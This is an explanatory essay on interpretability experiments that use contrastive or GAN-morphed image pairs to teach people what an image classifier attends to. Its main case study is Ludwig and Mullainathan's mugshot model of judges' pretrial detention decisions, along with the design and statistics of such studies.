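# Learning what an image model attends to from contrastive image pairs

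## What the experiment measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wolf" rather than "husky", or a probability, such as a one-in-four chance that a judge will jail the person in the photograph. Modern classifiers can have tens of millions of parameters, and reading them does not reveal which visible feature of the picture produced the output. One way to find out is to let people learn it from examples. Researchers show participants a contrastive pair (two images that differ in the model's prediction or in their class), ask for a guess, give the right answer, and measure whether the guesses improve over many pairs.

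The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), ran a version with faces. A participant sees two synthetic mugshots of recognisably the same face, with slight differences, and has to pick the one with the higher predicted risk of detention. She learns at once which answer was right, earns five cents if it was hers, and moves on to the next pair. Nobody tells her which part of the face matters. After fifty pairs, the researchers ask her to describe the difference in words.

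### What a saliency map leaves out

The more common tool for this job is the saliency map, an overlay that marks the pixels or regions that most affect a model's prediction. A simple kind uses the gradient dm/dx, where m(x) is the model's output for an image x. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly, and the map highlights the pixels where this effect is large.

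If the saliency map for a cat detector highlights the whiskers, a viewer still cannot tell whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the animal more dog-like to the model, or whether the evenness of the whiskers matters, as Ludwig and Mullainathan point out. The gradient's sign at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the model's score, but a viewer cannot translate that into a change in the whiskers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) make the same complaint about ears in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, since a highlighted ear could matter because it is pointed or because it has a narrow base. Some features also aren't confined to one part of the image. When Ludwig and Mullainathan built a model that estimates age from a mugshot, its saliency map highlighted almost the whole face.

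Unlike the map, a contrastive pair shows the viewer the feature in both states and which state goes with the higher prediction. The experiment tests whether people learn this from the pairs, and it has to rule out several other reasons why their scores might rise.

### The parts of the design

The task is a forced choice between two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also required a prediction on every item, because if people could skip items, an explanation that covers only a few special cases would look better than it is.

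Feedback lets participants learn during the task. In their tests with real mugshots, Ludwig and Mullainathan treated the first 10 of 50 pairs as learning trials and scored only the last 40. Feedback continued through those 40, so participants were still learning while being scored, and their average score can understate what they knew by the end. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of pairs seen, shows final accuracy better.

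Other teams separate teaching from testing. Colin and colleagues ran three rounds, each with five training images followed by seven new images for which participants predicted the model's output. Participants saw the model's prediction for each training image, in most groups with a saliency map, but the test did not include the map. Otherwise, a map whose pattern simply encoded the model's output would let people score perfectly without learning how the model works. A test that uses unaltered images after training on altered or highlighted ones is a transfer test. This is a stricter measure, since a participant might learn to spot some quirk of the editing that never occurs in an ordinary photograph.

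Measuring improvement also requires a baseline. Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations, using text and tabular data instead of images. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but studying the same material twice is also practice. Colin and colleagues object to this kind of fixed order for that reason, and put different people in each condition instead.

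One of Colin and colleagues' control groups saw images and predictions with no map. In a test with leaves from two plant families, that group improved from 70.1% correct after the first round to 78.6% after the third. The groups with maps finished between 79.5% and 86.3%, so without this control, the maps would have been credited with much of what people learned from the images alone. Another control group saw a map computed without using the model, to check whether any overlay makes people look harder. This map did not help much. The group did slightly worse than the group without maps in two of the three tests and slightly better in the third. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but these results don't support a claim that strong.

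### Three answer keys

What a score means depends on the answer key, that is, on what counts as correct.

With the **true class** as the key, an answer is correct if it matches what the photograph actually shows. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked participants to sort photographs of birds into two species and scored them against the birds' actual species. A rise in accuracy under this key shows that people have learned to tell the birds apart, and this work is called machine teaching because the model serves as the teacher. The rise does not necessarily show that people have learned anything about the model, since a participant could succeed by looking at the beak while the model relies on the wing. A participant who had learned to imitate the model perfectly would be marked wrong on every photograph it misclassifies.

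When the answer key is the **model's prediction**, a participant is marked correct for agreeing with the model, even if the model is wrong. Ludwig and Mullainathan used both keys in one project. For real mugshots, the feedback was the judge's actual decision. No judge had ruled on the synthetic faces, so the feedback for those was the model's prediction. Any comparison of the two sets of scores therefore reflects a change in the key as well as in the pictures.

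When a model is usually right, people can predict its answers without knowing anything about it. For example, a person who can tell a husky from a wolf will predict an accurate husky-or-wolf classifier quite well. Colin and colleagues dealt with this by using a classifier that relied on the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal, and by choosing images so that the model was wrong on half of them. Recognizing the animal then predicts the model's answer no better than chance. Hase and Bansal similarly balanced their items, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class. With this balancing, a rise in agreement shows that people have learned something about the model itself, but not what they have learned. A participant might respond to the picture's overall brightness while the model responds to snow, and their answers would still agree on most images.

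The remaining answer key is a **known feature**, one that researchers have already established drives the model. They can arrange this by building the data themselves. *Two4Two* (2021) describes a set of artificial images with planted biases in colour and rotation, so participants' reports of which features the model uses can be checked. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used the same images to test two explanation methods. Success on this kind of test comes closest to showing that people have found what the model relies on. However, the images are much simpler than photographs, and the researchers must already know what the model relies on, which in practice is what the experiment would be run to discover.

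### Predicting, naming, and naming the right thing

A participant may score highly against the model's prediction and still be unable to say what she is going by. Psychologists who study category learning have long distinguished between learning a category and being able to state a rule for it. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* gives the example of a category whose members are mostly small, mostly round and mostly shiny. No single feature works as a rule, and people may learn such a category implicitly, by associating features with responses. Psychologists disagree about how deep the distinction goes. One influential theory assigns the two kinds of learning to separate mental systems, partly because delayed feedback impaired implicit learning but not verbal learning. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter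 and colleagues, 2025) reports that this difference disappeared in an earlier study that gave both tasks the same number of relevant dimensions, although that study also changed the images.

Researchers who run pair experiments do not need to settle that, but they must separately ask participants to name the feature. A participant who chooses correctly may be unable to describe the feature usefully, and scientists need a verbal description to form a testable hypothesis. A feature is legible if people can use it to predict the model and, ideally, also name it.

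The name can then be wrong, because people may agree on a description that fits the pairs they saw but refers to something that only correlates with what the model uses. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked the name by having other people rate real mugshots for the named feature and comparing the ratings with the model's predictions. This catches descriptions that participants projected onto the images. It is less effective at catching features that correlate with the real one, since those would also correlate with the predictions. Separating them requires changing the named feature while holding the rest of the image fixed, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

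### How many correct answers are enough

A participant who guesses on all 40 forced-choice trials will get 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. She has a 7.7% chance of getting 25 or more right and a 4.0% chance of getting 26 or more. So 26 correct, or 65%, is the lowest score that guessing reaches less than 5% of the time. A participant with 24 correct may have learned something, but that score is not enough evidence of it.

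Shorter tests are harder for an individual to pass. On a round of seven items, such as Colin and colleagues used, a guesser gets six or seven right about 6% of the time, so only a perfect score passes the same threshold. In a large group, some people will pass by luck. If 54 participants all guess on 40 trials, about two should reach the 26 correct answers needed to pass.

For these reasons researchers mostly report group averages. With 54 people completing 40 trials each, there are 2,160 answers. The standard deviation of the group's accuracy under pure guessing is then only 1.1 percentage points, so an average of 52% already counts as better than chance. An effect can be detectable and still be small. On pairs of real mugshots, Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants averaged 51.4%, which is reliably above chance but only about half an extra correct answer in forty. An average also doesn't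 show whether everyone learned a little or a few people learned a lot.

### Prediction as a test of explanations

The idea of judging an explanation by whether people can then predict the model is older than most of these experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers were judging interpretability largely by a sense that one knows it when one sees it. Among their remedies were simplified tasks for ordinary people. In *forward simulation* a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In *counterfactual simulation* she receives an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. (They also list a "binary forced choice", but by this they mean choosing the better of two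 explanations, which is a different task from the one described above.)

Hase and Bansal made counterfactual simulation easier to score by showing participants an edited version of the input and asking them to predict whether the output changes. Researchers still use both forward and counterfactual simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to explanations of language models, while *VisionLogic* (2025) trained participants on images with explanations and the model's predictions, then tested them on images alone. Judging which of two images has the higher prediction is closest to forward simulation, except that the pair has to serve as the explanation because no separate one accompanies the input.

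Explanations that look sensible often fail this test. Hase and Bansal tried five methods in 39 sessions with students and found clear gains in two cases. LIME, which lists the features that matter most near a given input, raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on tabular data. A method that shows the most similar stored example raised it by about 10 points on edited inputs. The margins of error were wide, so some of the other methods may also help a little. Students' ratings of the explanations could not replace the test. On film reviews, a rating one point higher on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no relation.

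The results for saliency maps are more mixed, and they bear on the complaint about whiskers and ears. Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of people trained with a map by the accuracy of people trained without one, so a score of 1 means no benefit. For the husky-or-wolf classifier, the best of six kinds of map scored 1.34. In that case, the map's location on the snow is nearly a complete explanation. For a classifier that had to separate kit foxes from red foxes, none of the six gave a significant benefit. Colin and colleagues also used a computed measure of how alike two image regions look to people. By this measure, the highlighted regions of the two foxes were very similar, and across the three tests, maps helped less as similarity rose. Three tests are few for such a conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if people were looking in the right place and could not tell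 what to look for there. *CRAFT* (2022), which adds visual concepts to the maps to show people what to look for, reports a significant improvement in two of three test scenarios.

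## Why a matched pair can teach, and how one is made

Photographs of a kit fox and a red fox differ in pose, lighting, background and dozens of other ways, most of which have nothing to do with how a model tells the species apart. Mugshots also differ in so many ways that people would have noticed meaningless patterns if Ludwig and Mullainathan had shown them only real faces with high and low predicted risk. Their morphed pairs keep the face nearly constant and change mainly the features that affect the prediction. How much this should help depends on how many explanations a viewer could still believe after seeing each pair, which we can count in a simplified case.

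### Counting the surviving explanations

Suppose images vary in k features, each present in half the images and independent of the others. Only the first feature determines the label. The learner doesn't know this, so she considers every rule of the form "the label is feature j" or "the label is the opposite of feature j". With k = 100, there are 200 such rules, and one is true.

She now sees a random pair with opposite labels. The two images differ on the first feature and on about half of the other 99. The false rule "the label is feature 37" fits the pair only if feature 37 is present in the image labeled "yes" and absent from the one labeled "no". Each of these has probability 1/2, so the rule fits with probability 1/4. The opposite rule has the same probability. With k features, an average of 2(k−1)/4^n false rules therefore fit all n pairs. For k = 100, that is about 50 after one pair,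 12 after two, 3 after three and 0.8 after four.

When two images with different labels differ only in the first feature, no other feature can explain the labels. Feature 37, for example, is the same in both images, so neither a rule based on it nor the opposite rule would give them different labels. The same is true of the other 98 irrelevant features. The pair also shows which value of the first feature goes with each label.

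On this count the advantage of matched pairs looks modest. Six random pairs eliminate every false rule about 95% of the time, and if the learner started with a million unrelated rules, ten pairs would leave about one. A computer with a list of the features would hardly need matched pairs, but a person has no such list. After the first random pair, she would have to keep fifty candidates in mind, including some features she hasn't noticed yet, and check each against the next pair. With a matched pair, she only has to find one difference.

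Elimination also requires reliable labels, and a judge's decision depends on many things a photograph doesn't show. Ludwig and Mullainathan's model, which uses only the face, ranks a randomly chosen jailed defendant above a randomly chosen released one 62.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.625). Suppose the true rule picks the right image in 62.5% of pairs and each of the 198 false rules does so in 50%. A learner who drops a rule at its first mistake will drop the true one within four pairs about 85% of the time. She has to count each rule's correct picks instead. After fifty pairs, the true rule will have about 31 right, but about a dozen false rules will have at least that many by luck. She would need somewhat more than a hundred pairs before the expected number of false rules matching the true one fell below one.

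People who guess at real mugshots are in roughly this position, which makes their average of 51.4% less surprising. For morphed pairs, the model's own prediction determines the correct answer. That prediction never varies for a given image, so if people do better on morphed pairs, cleaner labels may be part of the reason. Showing people real faces and scoring their answers against the model's prediction would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures.

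### What people learn by comparing

Some findings from psychology on learning by comparison seem at first to count against contrastive pairs. *Comparison processes in category learning* (2008) concludes from a theoretical analysis that, in most everyday situations, comparing two objects from the same category is far more informative than comparing two from different categories.

In the counting model, suppose two of the 100 features matter, and objects belong to the same class only if they match on both. Two objects from the same class will differ on about 49 of the 98 irrelevant features, and the learner can rule out all of those. If the objects come from different classes, they will differ on about 50 features, and she can conclude only that at least one of the 50 matters. But if they differ on exactly one feature, that feature must matter. Such pairs are rare in everyday life, which is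 the reason for making them.

A pair can contain enough information without the viewer being able to use it. *The development of category learning strategies* (2009) reports an experiment in which adults and children compared pairs of novel objects with four features, two of which determined the category. The researchers chose the pairs so that same-class and different-class comparisons carried the same amount of information. Children aged 6 to 9½ learned from same-class pairs as well as older children and adults did. But they failed to learn the categories from different-class pairs alone, whereas the older children and adults succeeded. The mugshot participants were adults, so the young children's failure does not directly count against the method.

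A larger study with adults and a real classifier supports the same conclusion. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment in which 1,150 people drew common objects for a program to recognise. When the program got a drawing wrong, some participants saw other people's drawings of the object they had meant to draw, such as an avocado. Others saw similar drawings from different classes, such as pears or potatoes. The same-class examples improved people's ratings of how well they understood the system, but the different-class examples did not. These were only people's own ratings of their understanding, however. The drawings were also ordinary ones that differed in many ways, and a participant might see examples from three other classes at once.

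A series of matched pairs can supply some of what same-class comparison offers. The face stays nearly the same within each pair, but the person, hair and lighting change from one pair to the next. A participant who sees the same difference recur in fifty faces learns that the rest can vary without affecting the answer. Hammer (2015), in *Impact of feature saliency on visual category learning*, similarly notes that everyday objects in one category may differ in a conspicuous feature, while a less conspicuous one best separates them from another category. A learner who relies on the conspicuous feature will then make mistakes, and comparing objects whose category she knows can correct her.

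*Learning concepts and categories* (2008) more directly supports showing contrasting images together. The psychologists Kornell and Bjork had people study paintings by several artists and then identify the artists of new paintings. People who studied the artists in mixed order did better than people who studied one artist at a time. Participants rated the one-artist-at-a-time order as more effective, even after their own test results had shown otherwise.

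Mixing paintings by different artists puts more time between paintings by the same artist, which generally helps memory, and also puts different artists next to each other. Kang and Pashler (2012) tested these effects separately in *Learning Painting Styles*. Their first experiment, as Zulkiply (2012) describes it, used 72 paintings by three artists. One group studied the artists in separate blocks with added time between paintings. It did no better than a group that studied the same blocks without the gaps, and both did worse than a group that saw the artists mixed. In a second experiment, people who saw paintings by different artists side by side did as well as people who saw them mixed, and better than people who saw one artist at a time. Kang and Pashler conclude that mixing helps because it makes the contrast between the styles easier to see.

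*What you learn is more than what you see*, a review by Carvalho and Goldstone (2015), describes an experiment with materials closer to the mugshots. Researchers showed people pairs of similar morphed faces, either together or one after the other. People were later better at telling the faces apart if they had seen them together. The review also reports cases in which studying one category at a time works better. *Comparisons promote a tradeoff between generalization and individuation* (Ichien and Kan, 2025) summarises when this happens. Studying one category at a time helps when the members of a category look little alike and the categories are also unlike each other, because the hard part is finding what the members share. Mixing categories helps when everything looks alike, as morphed pairs clearly do, because the hard part is finding what separates the categories.

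Looking for differences may make it harder to learn something that carries over to new images, though. Ichien and Kan showed 352 people pairs of paintings, each pair by a single artist, and asked half of them to describe a similarity and half a difference. In a surprise test on new paintings, people had to say whether each was by an artist whose work they had just seen. The similarity group got 68% right and the difference group 64%. In a second experiment, the difference group was better at recognising the particular paintings they had studied. By analogy, a participant who looks for differences between two faces might remember those faces well but learn less that applies to new ones. The analogy is loose because the differences between two paintings by the same artist don't help identify the artist, whereas a morphed pair differs in what the model uses. Testing participants on new images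 would settle whether the same problem occurs with morphed pairs.

Guessing may also hinder learning. Patterson and Kurtz (2020), in *Comparison-based learning of relational categories (you'll never guess)*, compared people who guessed a category before seeing the answer with people who studied labeled examples. When the examples came in pairs, studying worked better than guessing, whether the two came from the same category or different ones. Their categories depended on how the parts of an object relate to each other, so the result may not hold for a feature such as a beard. If it does, an experiment that makes people guess on every pair can measure a learning curve, but people will learn less than they would by studying labeled pairs.

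### Following the gradient

To make a matched pair, researchers need a way of changing an image so that the prediction moves and little else does. The obvious method takes the gradient behind a saliency map, ∇m(x), and changes all the pixels of an image x a little in the direction that raises the prediction m(x):

x ← x + η∇m(x)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Repeating the step should give an image with a higher prediction, and subtracting instead of adding should give one with a lower prediction.

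The problem is that tiny effects from many pixels can add up to a large change in the prediction. A 512 × 512 colour image contains 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose that changing each number by one brightness level out of 255, up or down according to the gradient, raises the predicted probability by one in a million. No viewer would notice a change of one level, but if the effects are additive, the prediction rises by 0.79, enough to move a defendant from very low predicted risk to very high. Researchers call an image edited this way an adversarial example.

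Larger steps make the change visible but not meaningful. Almost none of the possible settings of an image's 786,432 numbers produce a face, and most produce something like static. The model learned from faces, so its training didn't constrain its output for other images. The gradient points in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, usually away from the set of realistic images, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call the face manifold. When they tried this method on a model that predicts age, the resulting picture had a different predicted age but no longer looked like a real face.

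A common remedy is to ask for the smallest change that works. The Min-Edit method, which Delaney and colleagues use as a baseline, searches for an image I′ that minimises

(b(I′) − p)² + λ‖I − I′‖₁

where b(I′) is the model's probability for the desired class, p is the target for that probability, and the last term adds up the pixel changes from the original image I. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the changes small. This prevents the image from dissolving into static, but it rewards exactly the sort of edit that nobody can see.

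Ludwig and Mullainathan's solution is to move through a space in which nearly every point is a face. They trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two models that compete. One is a generator G that makes images, and the other tries to tell them from real mugshots. As each improves, the generator's images become harder to distinguish from the real ones. The trained generator turns a list of numbers z into a face G(z), and the possible values of z make up its latent space. Making a pair then takes these steps:

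1. Pick a random z, generate the face G(z), and compute the model's prediction for it.
2. Work out how the prediction would change if each number in z changed slightly.
3. Take a small step, z ← z + η∇m(G(z)), where the gradient is now with respect to z, and generate the new face.
4. Compute the gradient again at the new face, since it will have changed, and repeat until the prediction reaches the desired level or stops rising.
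5. Go back to the first z and repeat the procedure with a minus sign to get a face with a lower prediction.

The generator filters the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀ∇ₓm, where ∇ₓm is the old pixel gradient and J records how much each pixel changes when each number in z changes. A pattern of pixel changes that the generator cannot make contributes nothing to the step. This removes most scattered speckle but keeps a change such as a longer beard, if the generator can draw one.

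The same idea works from an existing picture. Revise, another method that Delaney and colleagues tested, first finds the z that best reproduces the picture, then takes small steps in latent space until the model's prediction changes. Because the generator redraws the whole image, the result may differ from the original in places unrelated to the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan use generated faces for both images in a pair, which avoids comparing a photograph with an imitation of it. Instead of searching latent space this way, other researchers swap regions between two real photographs or edit with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in stages.

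### What the generator leaves out and what it adds

A generator can only draw what it has learned to draw. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that their GAN, which learned from mugshots, would never produce a celebrity portrait. If their model relied on neck tattoos and the generator had never learned to draw them, no step in latent space would produce a tattoo, and participants would see pairs that differed in some weaker feature, or hardly at all. They might learn that weaker feature well, but their scores and descriptions would not show that the most important one was missing.

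The generator can also change more than is needed to change the model's output. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the method needs nearby points in latent space to look alike to a person, because otherwise a small step would alter the face in many irrelevant ways. Random side effects would vary from pair to pair, and participants could discount them, but consistent side effects are a worse problem. If most of the bearded men in the training photographs are old, the generator may have a direction in latent space that both lengthens the beard and adds wrinkles. Then, even if the model responds only to beards, the man with the longer beard in each pair will also look older.

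In the counting model, the false rule "the label is age" survives every such pair. A random pair leaves many false rules, but each further random pair removes three-quarters of those that remain. Morphed pairs may leave only one or two, but fifty more pairs from the same generator won't remove them. Participants could then predict the model almost perfectly and still name the wrong feature. Detecting this mistake would require images in which the beard changes and the wrinkles don't.

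Some unexpected changes correctly show what the model uses. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention that localities with different detention rates might photograph people against different backgrounds. The morphing might then change the background because the model uses it, which would disappoint someone who hoped to learn about faces.

Invisible edits also remain a problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan reply that adversarial examples are rare in nature and usually occur only when someone makes them deliberately, but following a gradient to raise a prediction is a standard way of making them. The generator offers better protection because it blocks many of the pixel patterns that such edits depend on. It may not block all of them, because a generator that draws skin and hair well must be able to draw fine texture. This failure would at least show up in the results, since people's accuracy stays near 50%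 if they can't see what changed. Accuracy wouldn't reveal a beard that always comes with wrinkles, because it would stay high.

### How people would edit the image

Someone making pairs has to decide how large the change should be. A minimal edit stays closest to what the model needs, and Delaney and colleagues asked whether it is also the edit a person would make. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits and gave 50 images it had mislabeled to 42 computer science students, along with a drawing tool. The students were told the right and wrong labels for each image, such as a 5 labeled as a 3, and asked to draw or erase to help the classifier label it correctly. Half of them were told to make the smallest possible changes.

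The researchers gave the same 50 images to four automatic methods, including Min-Edit and Revise. The other two also search for small changes, but penalize images that look unlike the training data. They measure this with an autoencoder, a model that compresses and then reconstructs an image, because it reconstructs unusual images badly.

People changed the images more than Min-Edit and the two autoencoder methods did, even when told to make the smallest possible changes, though that instruction reduced the size of their edits. Revise's changes were about as large as people's or larger, depending on the measure of distance. The human versions also looked more like typical examples of the right digit. Delaney and colleagues ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and averaged its confidence in the right label. The average was 0.94 for the human edits, between 0.59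 and 0.66 for Min-Edit and the autoencoder methods, and 0.33 for Revise.

A pilot with five people and 30 quick drawings had similar results. When the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades. Three of the automatic methods made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels, and Revise found no solution. Revise failed on many of the drawings, and an earlier study had reported a 22% failure rate on handwritten digits. Taking the steps in latent space therefore does not guarantee an image that the model accepts.

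Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make large, meaningful edits guided by a typical example of the class. Their method may exaggerate this, because they averaged the participants' versions of each image to get one human edit to compare with one machine edit, and an average of many drawings will look more typical than most of the individual drawings. The human edits also didn't score best on every measure, since Revise did better on both sets of images in a test of how far an image lies from its neighbours in the data.

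A larger reason not to treat the human edits as the ideal is that the students knew what a 5 looks like but had no special knowledge of the classifier. They drew what makes a 5 a 5, which is right for teaching someone digits but may mislead someone learning what the model relies on, because a slightly longer top stroke might have been enough for the classifier to label the image a 5. The study also measured only which images people make and did not test which images they learn from.

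*Feature saliency and feedback information interactively impact visual category learning* (Hammer, Sloutsky and Grill-Spector, 2015) distinguishes attentional learning, in which people find out which features matter, from perceptual learning, in which they get better at seeing subtle differences. A matched pair helps a lot with finding the feature that matters, but it doesn't make a faint difference visible. Enlarging the difference gives the generator more room to change other things as well. When participants do badly on a set of pairs, it matters whether they misread a difference or didn't see one. Asking them first whether the two images differ at all would distinguish these cases.

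## Mugshot pairs: learning to predict a model of judges

In the United States, a judge usually decides within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home, typically for two to four months. By law, the judge should base the decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence, but studies have found that judges misjudge this risk and respond to things unrelated to it. Ludwig and Mullainathan used the morphed faces to investigate what else affects the decision.

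### What the model predicts

They collected three years of arrest records, court decisions and mugshots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They trained their models on 22,696 arrests and measured accuracy on another 9,604, in 23.3% of which judges had jailed the defendant. They also set aside 19,009 arrests until a journal had accepted the article, so that they couldn't adjust their methods to fit those cases. The main findings were similar in the set-aside arrests.

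The image model is a fifty-layer neural network that was trained on everyday photographs before it was given any mugshots. It takes only the mugshot and returns the probability that the judge jailed the person. Its AUC of 0.625 is low for an image classifier; models that tell dogs from cats can reach about 0.99. But judges are hard to predict even with much more information. When Ludwig and Mullainathan combined the image model with one that uses the charge, the criminal record, age and sex, the AUC rose only to 0.780. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the photograph alone provides 0.125 of the combined model's 0.280 improvement over guessing, or about 45% of what can be predicted. Measured by the share of variance explained, the photograph's contribution is about 27%.

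The effect is also large in practical terms. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the model's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. By comparison, the jailing rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by 4.8 points.

The model learned from judges' decisions, so these results don't show that it can recognise a criminal from a face, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call the long-discredited idea behind phrenology. Its predictions do correlate with rearrest, however, so judges might be using the face as a reasonable clue to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked this with a rough calculation. A one-unit rise in the model's prediction goes with a 0.70 rise in the probability of jail, while a one-unit rise in a separate estimate of rearrest risk goes with a 0.61 rise in that probability. If judges cared about the face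 only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the model's prediction should go with a rise of 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, in the probability of rearrest. Among released defendants, the actual rise was 0.61.

They tentatively conclude that the model has picked up errors by judges. The caution is justified, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and police officers who make arrests may respond to faces too. The pair experiment doesn't depend on whether judges have a good reason for responding to something in the picture, because its participants only had to learn what changes the model's prediction.

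The picture shows the defendant from the shoulders up, so it also includes some clothing. In the 2023 working-paper version, Ludwig and Mullainathan mention that some people appear to be wearing jail jumpsuits, perhaps because they were already in custody when charged. A jumpsuit would be a strong clue to detention. The researchers dropped arrests made while the defendant was already in jail, which should remove many of these cases.

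The model relies partly on familiar features such as sex. Men's predicted probability of jail is about 12 percentage points higher than women's, and sex alone accounts for nearly 20% of the variation in the predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then added age, race, skin tone, ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each person looked, and ordinary people's guesses about whom the judge had jailed. Together with sex, these features accounted for only 22.3% of the variation. The model predicted judges' decisions nearly as well after they controlled for them, so at least some of the remaining variation came from something informative in the pictures that they had no name for.

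### Age as a trial run

They first tried their tools on age, a feature that everybody can recognise. The saliency map for their model of age highlighted almost the whole face. This is accurate, since skin, hair, eyes and jaw all change with age. But a viewer couldn't tell from the map alone that the model was predicting age, because a model of sex or tiredness might highlight much the same pixels. If the map is this unhelpful for age, it is unlikely to reveal a feature that nobody has thought of.

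The argument is convincing, but the evidence is one illustrated face, which the researchers judged themselves. They did not train participants with saliency maps and measure their performance. Colin and colleagues' experiments suggest this is worth measuring, because maps helped people with one classifier but not with another.

They tested the morphed pairs on 52 workers recruited through Prolific, an online platform. Each worker saw 50 pairs of faces drawn at random from a bank of 100. In each pair, one face had a higher predicted age. Participants knew that the two images differed in some hidden characteristic, but not which one. They chose the face that seemed to have more of it, then saw the right answer. Over the last 40 pairs, they picked the older face 97.8% of the time. When they described the difference in their own words, 81.5% of the descriptions referred to age or hair colour.

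This shows that the procedure can work. The generator could draw the feature, following the gradient changed it in the right direction, and people could recover it from feedback alone. But it is a very easy test of learning. Adults already know how to judge age from a face, so they only had to discover that age was the answer, and most had probably done so before scoring began at the eleventh pair. As Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge in the working paper, age differences between faces are also larger than the differences that go with detention. A harder test would have used a known feature that people can see but wouldn't think of first, such as the distance between the eyes. Their list of experiments doesn't include one, so after age, which almost everyone finds immediately, they went straight to a feature that nobody had identified.

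### The learning curve

For the main test, 54 Prolific workers each saw 50 pairs, again drawn from a bank of 100, in which the faces differed in predicted probability of jail. They received $3.00 for taking part and five cents for each correct answer. A worker who guessed throughout would earn a bonus of about $1.25, and one who got two-thirds right would earn about $1.68. The difference of roughly 40 cents gave workers some incentive to find the pattern, but not a strong one.

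The model's predictions for the two faces in a pair are far apart. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's illustrated pair, the predicted probability is 13% for one face and 41% for the other. In the working paper, they describe moving each face until its prediction fell to 10% or rose to 35%, which puts the pair in the bottom and top tenths of predictions. The lower face in the illustrated pair stops at 13% rather than 10%, so the settings may have changed between versions. In either case, the gap is at least as large as the one between the bottom and top quarters of real mugshots, where the average predictions are 12.7% and 33.2%.

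In the age test, participants were told to look for a hidden characteristic. Here they had to say which defendant would be detained, so they started with their own beliefs about whom judges jail, which could be wrong. Because the feedback came from the model, participants whose beliefs disagreed with it had to drop them and find something better. The wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference between the two tests. Giving the same detention pairs to people with the "hidden characteristic" instructions would show how much.

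Participants did little better than chance on the first few pairs. Their accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher after 20 pairs and reached 67% after 30.

Each position in the sequence, such as everybody's thirtieth pair, has only 54 answers, so the standard error of the group's accuracy there is 6.8 points if the true rate is 50% and 6.4 points if it is 67%. A result of 67% at a single position (36 of 54 people correct) is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 54% to 80%. If everyone were guessing, 36 or more would be right at a given position about 1% of the time, and there would be a fair chance of this happening at least once over 50 positions.

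If the 67% is instead an average over ten neighbouring positions, it is based on 540 answers, and its standard error is about two points, or nearer three if some people learned much more than others. Ludwig and Mullainathan don't specify in the main text whether it is for a single position or an average. A rise from 51% to 67% is only 1.7 standard errors if it is between two single positions, which isn't convincing by itself, but four or five if it is between two ten-position averages. They describe the improvement as a trend over successive pairs, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of two points, but an average for the last 20 pairs would have been easier to interpret.

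If the improvement is real, it can't come from remembering particular faces, because each participant saw 50 different pairs and every answer was about a new face. Participants must have learned something from earlier pairs that helped them with later ones.

It is less clear how participants reached the 67% average. They might all have learned a vague rule that works two-thirds of the time. About 18 of the 54 might have learned to answer perfectly while the other 36 guessed. Or they might all have found the difference in a third of the pairs and guessed at the rest, because the feature they had learned was visible only in some faces. These possibilities have different implications for whether the model's feature is legible. If only some people find it, researchers can rely on those people to describe it. If it appears only in some pairs, the model must be using something else in the others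 that participants have missed.

Scores for individual participants and pairs would help separate these cases. About 27 people saw each pair in the bank, around 11 of them after their thirtieth trial. A pair that nearly everyone got right late in the experiment would be easy to tell from one on which they guessed. Ludwig and Mullainathan have put the article's data in a public archive, so this analysis may be possible without rerunning the experiment.

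### The comparison with real mugshots

Ludwig and Mullainathan contrast this result with that of a much larger experiment on real mugshots, in which 595 participants each judged 50 pairs. In every pair, one defendant had gone to jail and the other had gone home, and both were of the same sex, race and five-year age band. The payments were the same, and participants again received feedback after each guess. They averaged 51.4% over 23,800 scored answers, so the standard error is only about 0.3 points.

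This percentage and the 67% aren't directly comparable, because answers for the real mugshots were scored against the judge's decision and answers for the morphed pairs against the model's prediction. The difference between them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Ludwig and Mullainathan's conclusion that morphing makes the model's feature easier to learn.

Someone who had learned the model so well that she always picked the face with the higher prediction would score 100% on morphed pairs. On real pairs, she would be right only when the model is right, which is 62.5% of the time for randomly chosen pairs.

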